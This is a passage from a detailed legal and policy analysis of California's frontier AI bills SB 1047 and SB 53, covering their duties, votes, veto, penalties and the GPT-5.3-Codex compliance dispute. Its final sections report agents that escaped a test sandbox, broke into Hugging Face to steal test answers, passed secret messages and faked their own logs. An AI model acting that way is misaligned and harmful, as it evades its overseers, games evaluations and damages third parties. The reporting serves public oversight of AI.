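- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

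The developer could argue that it followed its framework, since it had changed the text before release, but this would help little because the change made the framework worse. The comparison with competitors would also count against the developer, as would any failure to test the filter against a well-known trick. The developer might reply that the trial would have produced an ambiguous result, or that the filter was the more useful precaution, and expert witnesses would probably disagree about both points. Still, these facts suggest a breach, because the developer knew of a warning sign and dropped the check it had designed for that situation.

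If neither competitor had run a trial and both had relied on similar filters, the developer's case would be much stronger. But a court could still find that the whole industry had taken too little care.

The bill also required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. From 2027, California's own guidance on preventing unreasonable risks would have given courts another standard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Guide to SB 1047* that this guidance was not mandatory. With few official standards and only a handful of developers at the frontier, courts would probably have relied heavily on what those developers did. A company would therefore have had more reason to match its competitors' safeguards than to exceed them.

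If the developer in this example had only a duty to follow its own framework, it could have escaped liability by changing the framework before releasing the model. Under SB 1047, that change could count as evidence against the developer.

### Arguments for and against

Supporters argued that the state had to act before a disaster. The Assembly committee's analysis cited a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms. The analysis also called the requirements "not onerous" and said the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". After the August amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, according to The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety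 bill*.

Brookings added that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. On this view, SB 1047 mostly spelled out what an existing duty required of AI developers. That is a good answer to anyone who thought the standard was radical, but it understates what the bill added. People normally sue after they are injured, whereas SB 1047 would have required tests, security and a shutdown capability before any harm occurred. It would also have barred some releases and let the Attorney General enforce these rules.

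Some opponents said that developers could not comply. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an exemption in earlier versions that freed a developer from most duties if it showed that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer had to show this before training, when there was no model to test. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22", and the Assembly committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it in June. Researchers at Caltech wrote that nobody could guarantee the safety of every possible use of a model. But Brookings pointed out that the text at the time required reasonable assurance and specified that this did not mean certainty.

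These changes did not resolve CalChamber's wider complaint that the requirements were vague and that developers would face too much liability for failing to foresee and block misuse by other people. A company in the example above might worry because it could not know in advance how a court would weigh a filter against a four-month trial. A more precise statute would have reduced this uncertainty, but the tests it wrote into law might soon have become outdated.

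Another dispute concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the shutdown duty would destroy open-source AI because developers cannot turn off copies they have given away. The June text was ambiguous about this, and the August amendments limited the duty to models under the developer's control. The duty of reasonable care was a harder problem for open developers. Brookings reported that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If such a model had dangerous abilities, a court might well have found it unreasonable to release the weights at all. The amended bill therefore still affected open models, though supporters could defend that result.

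Opponents also predicted damage to start-ups. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. But the bill's perjury clause would have applied only to deliberate lies, and the amendments removed it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, thought the bill's treatment of derivative models would entrench the largest companies and discourage new models. Few start-ups could have reached the $100 million threshold, so the direct burden on them would have been small. They might still have been affected indirectly if large developers had stopped releasing open models they could build on.

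In April, CalChamber (2024) had also argued that frontier AI safety was a matter for the federal government. Newsom later vetoed the bill but rejected this argument.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Of the nine senators who voted no in August, six had not voted in May and two had voted yes. Overriding the governor's veto would have required two-thirds of each house. The Senate's 30 votes met that threshold, but the Assembly's 48 were six short.

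In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected above all to the bill's use of model size. He contrasted a threshold based on cost and computing power with an evaluation of a system's actual risks. The Assembly committee had already accepted that the threshold was imperfect, since a smaller model might become dangerous and a larger one might turn out to be harmless. Its answer was to let the state update the computing threshold. Computing power was also practical to use, as in Biden's order, because developers knew it before training. The threshold only determined which models a developer had to examine, and whether the developer could release one depended on its risk, which Newsom wanted the law to take into account. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

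Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. SB 1047 did have this gap, since it had no equivalent of the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order. Only its whistleblower protections covered dangers from smaller models. But the natural remedy was to extend the bill to such models, which would have placed duties on some of the start-ups and academics whom opponents wanted to protect.

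He next objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. CalChamber had similarly argued that the state should regulate high-risk applications instead of the technology. Regulating applications suits harms such as discrimination in hiring, where the danger comes from how the employer uses the system. It works less well for biological weapons, because an attacker could get help from an ordinary chatbot. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, replied that if developers built unsafe systems, nobody could enforce limits on how people then used them. The bill also placed its duties on the developer, so a business that used a covered model to summarise emails had none.

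Newsom feared that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". People might have assumed that a model below the threshold was safe, a risk that any partial safety law carries. The bill offered a modest protection against overconfidence by requiring developers to tell the Attorney General every year how likely it was that following their own framework would fail to prevent critical harm, but the public would not necessarily have seen that assessment. The veto left the large models without the bill's safeguards. Legal Dive quotes Wiener as saying that companies now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The federal duties still in force covered only reporting.

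Finally, Newsom wrote that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and on an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He did not say how much evidence would be enough, and he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. The tests mandated by SB 1047 would have produced some of the evidence he wanted. He praised the US AI Safety Institute's work on guidance, although the bill would already have required developers to consider that guidance and the state to keep its own guidance consistent with it.

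The lack of evidence was a better argument against having courts decide whether precautions were adequate, because judges would have had little settled science to guide them. Newsom did not make that argument, and his veto message does not mention the reasonable-care standard or the shutdown duty. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols, with "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. He also wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

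## A duty to publish a safety framework and follow it: California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to help California find another approach. They were Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their working group published its final report on 17 June 2025. Senator Wiener wrote much of it into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide how strict the framework is.

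### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It started from an "evidence dilemma" described in the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early may require precautions that turn out to be useless, while one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. The California report proposed starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to disclose tests and report harm, and basing later rules on that evidence.

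The group called this approach "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should use their expertise. But they have commercial reasons to present their models as safe, so outsiders need ways to check their claims. The report's main cautionary examples are the tobacco and oil industries. In 1968, a study commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. The report does not accuse AI companies of similar motives, but it concludes that disclosure is not enough if companies can distort the evidence. It therefore also recommends independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm.

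AI companies were disclosing little at the time. The report cites a 2024 index of 14 major developers, which scored an average of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them. The report also found a gap in whistleblower law. Most existing protections cover employees who report illegal conduct, but a company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might not have broken any law.

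Newsom had wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence, and the report provided some. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Some scholars worry about "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents instead of changing what they do. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that transparency alone does not prevent harm, but expected it to help indirectly. Companies would compete to show good safety practices, and those with poor ones would be more exposed to lawsuits. Both effects require that outsiders can tell a good test from a bad one and confirm that the company ran the test.

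### How the bill grew and shrank

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. The early version mainly set out protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. In July, after the California report came out, Wiener added duties to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents.

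He then narrowed the bill to answer opponents' concerns. The main changes appear in a staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and in the successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025):

| | Earlier in 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Content of the framework | Testing procedures "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" ten topics |
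| Risk assessments for internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Certain employees only |
| False statements | Banned | Banned, unless made reasonably and in good faith |
| Changes to who is covered | By the Attorney General | By the legislature, on advice from a state department |

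The change to the framework's content drew less attention than the dropped audits or the lower penalty, but it affects everything that depends on the framework. A company that describes a general approach instead of detailing its specific tests can do many different things without breaking its word, so outsiders have less to check its conduct against.

The Senate accepted the final version 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). In his signing statement, summarised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there were no comprehensive federal rules.

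### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The count of computing operations includes later stages of training. A model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered. Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned someone else's model with 3 × 10^25 operations could have become a developer with full duties. SB 53 appears to exclude such a company unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

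A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a large corporation therefore counts as large immediately. An independent start-up that passes $500 million in 2026 takes on the heavier duties in 2027.

| Duty | Kind | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on each new model | Transparency | Every frontier developer |
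| Add risk assessments and their results to that report | Transparency | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a safety framework | Transparency | Large frontier developers |
| Follow the framework | Adherence | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Reporting | Large frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents | Reporting | Every frontier developer |
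| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Transparency | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false statement about following the framework | Transparency | Large frontier developers |
| Not silence or punish employees who report dangers | Whistleblower protection | Every frontier developer |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Whistleblower protection | Large frontier developers |

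### What the framework must contain

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests for them;
- the precautions it takes after those tests, and how it reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
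- the use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- the response to critical safety incidents;
- the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight;
- national and international standards, internal governance, and updates to the framework.

Most of these topics come from the Seoul commitments, but the law does not set a threshold, require a particular test or specify when a developer must stop. The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot contain becomes binding only if the company writes it into its framework. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that developers had to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could comply with the item on outside assessors by stating that it uses none.

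The definition of catastrophic risk also narrows what the framework has to cover. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that causes a billion dollars in damage seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the model. SB 1047 had covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure whether or not a person directed the model.

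The legislature acknowledged the limits of this approach in the law's opening findings, where it wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. SB 1047 would have made a similar standard enforceable, but SB 53 includes it only as a finding, with no penalty attached.

### Reports on new models

A frontier developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model by the day it deploys the model. Every report must give the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact it. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can include all this in a system card, the technical report that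 most of them already publish with a model.

The deadline would have mattered in Google's 2025 dispute with British lawmakers over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because SB 53 has no exception for previews. It exempts only access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model, and a company would have difficulty claiming that purpose for a product open to the public.

It is less clear when a change to an existing model requires a new report. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a case from February 2026. Google updated its Deep Think system, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher was writing for, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations therefore applied. It later said it had also run further safety evaluations.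 A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model. If so, Google may have been required to publish a report a week earlier. But under the law, each company must explain in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, so Google had some control over the standard.

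Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The retention rule makes it harder to destroy evidence before an investigation, but the act does not give the state a specific power to inspect the unredacted version.

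### Internal use and false statements

Many risks arise before a company releases a model, because its employees may already be using it to write code or do research. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need may see them.

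This partly restores the confidential reporting that ended when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, though the order covered much more. SB 53 also has a familiar weakness, since a company that has done no assessment has nothing to summarise. The framework gives some protection, because it must describe how the company assesses internal risks, and the company must carry out any assessment it promises in it.

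Even a developer too small to need a framework may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection also covers reports of dangers from a frontier developer's smaller models.

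The rules for retaliation claims favour employees. If an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can award legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating before the case is decided. Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and share reports with directors every quarter.

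The main weakness is the narrow definition of "covered employee." A software engineer outside the safety team who notices that a model has disabled its monitoring probably doesn't qualify. The definition also excludes contractors hired to test models, although they may be the first to see a problem. Bommasani and colleagues had noted that covering contractors would improve accountability but cost companies more.

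California's general whistleblower law fills part of this gap. It protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large frontier developer to break its own framework. An engineer who reports that the company skipped a promised biological test should therefore be protected, which closes the gap that the California report identified. But the law may not protect someone who reports a danger the framework doesn't mention. Under a weaker framework, fewer dangers count as violations, so most of the company's staff have less protection.

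### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty covers missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow a framework. Unlike the main penalty in SB 1047, it does not require harm or an imminent threat.

That makes violations easier to punish, but the penalties are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 17.5 hours. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at nearly $20 billion, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. For the $139 million model in the earlier example, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $13.9 million.

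The total penalty under SB 53 could be higher if a court counted several violations, but the law does not explain how to count them. If a company leaves out a safeguard for 60 days, a court might find one violation or 60.

The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing about a new model breaks the law but faces no fine under the act. The act also doesn't expressly authorize the Attorney General to block a release.

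### A weak framework kept and a strong one broken

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, illustrate the incentives created by SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework. Both are large frontier developers preparing to release similar models, and they worry that their models might help a novice make a biological weapon.

Alder's framework sets a very high threshold, treating a model as dangerous only if it can guide a complete novice through every step of making a new pathogen. Alder's own staff test for this with a multiple-choice quiz, and the chief executive makes the final decision. Alder's model does very well, but the company decides that this does not prove the model has reached the threshold, adds a simple filter and releases it. Alder describes all of this accurately in its model report.

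Birch promises a four-month laboratory trial with human participants, tests by two outside organisations and approval by a safety committee. After Alder's release, Birch stops its trial at two months, with the results still inconclusive. The outside organisations finish their tests, Birch installs a much better filter than Alder's, and the committee approves the release.

Birch has taken more care than Alder, but only Birch has broken the law. If Birch's model report states that the company completed every assessment in its framework, that statement is a second violation, and Birch could hardly claim good faith because it knew it had stopped the trial. Alder has complied, as long as its framework covers all the required topics and the company does not describe its quiz as a rigorous evaluation.

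A court applying SB 1047's standard of reasonable care would probably have judged Alder more harshly, because it would have compared Alder's quiz with Birch's trial.

There is a case for SB 53's result, since customers and the public may have relied on what Birch said it would do. Alder was honest, so a hospital or government department could read its framework and buy from someone else. People harmed by Alder's model could also sue under ordinary negligence law, which SB 53 leaves in place, and use the framework as evidence of carelessness. Bommasani and colleagues expected disclosure to create this pressure. But customers may care more about price than about biological risk, and a negligence claim comes only after someone has been hurt.

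### What stops a company from weakening its framework

Birch could also have easily avoided the violation by changing its framework first. A large frontier developer may change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the justification, so it would apparently be enough to say that a competitor had released a similar model.

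The law also gives companies a generous 30 days to publish a change to their framework. Suppose Birch replaces the four-month trial with a two-month trial on 1 March and releases the model on 2 March. It has until 31 March to publish the change, and the law does not specify whether the old version still binds the company until then. Birch would have to summarise its risk assessments in the model report on 2 March, so an attentive reader might notice the shorter trial, but might not realise that the company had dropped its promise of a longer one only the day before.

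The remaining deterrent is mostly the embarrassment of weakening a promise in public. Anthropic saw this as a benefit of the law when it published its framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major company to publish one. It also quotes the company's view that transparency commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly later", which is accurate, though companies can still abandon them openly.

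Developers can also keep their more demanding promises out of the framework that SB 53 requires, as Anthropic did with its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the company's required framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, significantly thinner because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding precautions to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the voluntary policy's implied commitment to pause, the clearest retreat since SB 53 took effect. The law did not cover this change because its rule on modifications applies only to the required framework.

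Gallagher's employer campaigns for stricter rules, and a thin legal document does not prove that a company's precautions are weak. But the law does give companies a reason to write a thin document, because it penalises them for missing targets and does not reward them for setting ambitious ones.

Strict promises can also distort a company's judgment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because a different finding could have forced a costly slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But any company that promises to stop at a threshold and does its own testing faces the same pressure under SB 53. Birch, for example, could avoid its strictest promises by interpreting an ambiguous test result as reassuring.

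### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of the duty to follow a published safety framework came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning that it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. OpenAI was not certain that the model could do this, but it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, one of which involved simulated network attacks, where it succeeded in 12 of 15.

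Some of the safeguards that the framework attached to this rating were meant to stop users from misusing the model. Others were meant to protect OpenAI from the model itself if it behaved deceptively, sabotaged work or hid its abilities while staff used it heavily for research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without this second group of safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

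OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. According to the system card, they applied only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every High model needed them for internal use. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, answered that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

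OpenAI had some monitoring of internal use, but it checked the model's activity only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal deployment. Its defence therefore depends mainly on its reading of the framework. If the Midas Project is right about the text, OpenAI has largely admitted that it did not meet the requirement.

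Even OpenAI's reading requires a judgment about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitutes and expert judgment, and concluded that the model had not shown the ability. The evidence in its system card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested improved autonomy over long tasks. But the security company Irregular found that the model could not solve any challenge in a set of complex, multi-stage attacks, and that in some tests it gave up or asked for hints. These results are a weak basis for leaving out a safeguard, though they do not show that OpenAI was wrong. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, but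 it did not take the same precaution with autonomy.

A court would also have to decide whether OpenAI adopted its framework to meet SB 53 and whether the disputed safeguards concern catastrophic risk, because the law enforces a framework only under those conditions. Nolan's February article treats OpenAI's commitments as legally binding. In July, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary, although EU law requires companies to have such a policy. In the answers reported in February, OpenAI disputed what its framework meant but not whether it was binding. The disputed safeguards fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk well, since they concern a model that acts without human oversight or escapes control.

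If the framework is binding, OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on false statements, not to the duty to follow the framework. A company that sincerely misread its own framework could still have violated it, though a court might consider the violation less severe and reduce the penalty. A later clarification would not obviously excuse an earlier release.

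Only the Attorney General can bring these questions to court. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires little more than that a company choose a safety plan and be honest about it. The dispute suggests that even these requirements can be hard to enforce when the company writes the plan in vague terms, interprets it and runs the tests that determine whether it applies.

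The argument resumed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models, both more capable than the earlier one, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI's own condition seemed to be met. The incident does not settle whether the earlier model had the same ability in February, but it shows how quickly OpenAI's narrower reading could stop supporting its position.

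Several experts also told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading supported this, but acknowledged that the definition left room for dispute. The definition refers to previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack might not have been serious enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating, but said it would publish a technical report after a review with external advisers.

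### Carnegie's study after the first year

When SB 53 passed, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Thirteen months later, both contributed to a much longer Carnegie study of how to implement the law. Ziosi and 12 co-authors (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call the law a critical first step and argue that it should be judged partly by whether it helps policymakers make better decisions later.

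They say California still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how to sort information about incidents. In their view, the state also needs stronger independent evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government, and a response to the possibility that AI could fully automate AI research.

The authors know the law well, but they also have ties to it. Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 California report, and Cuéllar helped lead it. By the time the study appeared, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic, and another co-author, Michael Chen, had moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports required by SB 53. Their criticisms of the law's implementation are therefore more telling than their support for its general approach.

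The level of detail in frameworks may be the hardest of these problems to solve under the existing law, because SB 53 does not authorise any agency to set a minimum. The Department of Technology will advise the legislature every year from 2027, but only on which models and developers the law should cover. The Attorney General could argue in court that a vague framework is not a "compliant document", and a judge would then have to decide how much a company must disclose about its "approach". Otherwise, the legislature would have to restore something like the requirement for specific detail that it removed in September 2025.

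## Reporting safety incidents, tested on the Hugging Face breach of 2026

SB 53 also requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to California. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. State officials concluded that the law did not require a report because the breach did not meet its definition of a critical safety incident.

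### What counts as an incident

The statute, in AGORA's copy, lists four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

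New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Only the item on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm. A company that discovers hackers have copied the weights of its best model does not have to report the theft under the first item until someone is hurt.

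SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which also counts the theft of weights if it leads to property damage. But that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, and does not add to what the company must report.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York's deadline is 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, California gives the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. California's 15 days run from the discovery of "the critical safety incident", so a developer that needs a month to establish whether its model was deceptive could argue that the 15 days start only after that month.

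The report can be very short. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, though the office does not have to review these reports. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year.

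### The breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and put the models in an isolated environment without internet access. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used a more capable, unreleased model. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, apparently without a person telling them to.

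Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing days later and announced the connection on 21 July. Nobody was physically injured, and the known financial damage was limited.

In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published more details from an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 agents had joined the attack. Agents had also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

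### Did the law require a report?

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on the attack that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The attack caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophe, so only the law's item on deceptive models could have applied. Arnold and Llerena had checked the breach against each part of that item in July and thought it arguably did not apply.

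They first asked whether the models had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which could count as deception. But they might just have used every available means to complete the task, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they did. The faked logs remove much of that doubt. An agent that falsifies a record of its own activity makes monitoring harder, whether or not it makes sense to say it intended to. Snow gave the state's conclusion before METR and Redwood published their finding about the logs.

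The law also excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking ability on set tasks, not deception or an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena therefore thought the breach arguably fell outside the exclusion. Under KQED's broader reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened during a test.

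The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI capabilities increase the possible consequences of an agent's actions, and that this breach fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. But the agents had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and had escaped their developer's control. SB 53 names both as ways a catastrophe could happen, so the breach differed from the law's examples mainly in scale. The law does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. The increase looks material compared with what OpenAI believed about its models in June, but it may not compared with the risk that any highly capable model poses.

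By the end of August, there was a reasonable case that OpenAI had to report the breach, though the state could still defend its conclusion. A company in OpenAI's position would have had 15 days to resolve all these questions itself, and it would have had a strong interest in deciding that it didn't have to report.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The final text from the California Legislature mostly supports him:

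| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Autonomous behaviour that no user requested; theft or escape of weights; critical failure of controls; unauthorised use to cause critical harm | Harm from access to weights, loss of control or a catastrophe; deception by a model |
| Actual harm | Not required | Required, except for deception |
| Link to severe harm | The event "demonstrably increases the risk" | For deception, it "demonstrates materially increased" risk |
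| Exception for tests | None | Tests designed to elicit the deception |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in urgent cases |

Two of SB 1047's four kinds of event fit the breach well, whether or not the models were deceptive. The models acted autonomously beyond their user's request, since OpenAI had asked them to solve a hacking test, not to attack another company. The isolated environment also failed, which looks like a critical failure of technical controls.

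But Wiener's claim depends on whether the breach demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued, as it could under SB 53, that an attack with limited damage did not increase that risk. That argument would have been somewhat weaker under SB 1047, which did not require the increase to be material and set a lower damage threshold for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

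The bill's deadline would also have left less time to debate the point. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If OpenAI reached that point on 21 July, when it announced its models' role, its report would have been due on 24 July. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 August.

The effective dates are consistent with Wiener's claim. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, and SB 1047 set no later date for incident reporting, so developers would have had to report incidents from January 2025. The main penalties and the annual audits would have started in January 2026.

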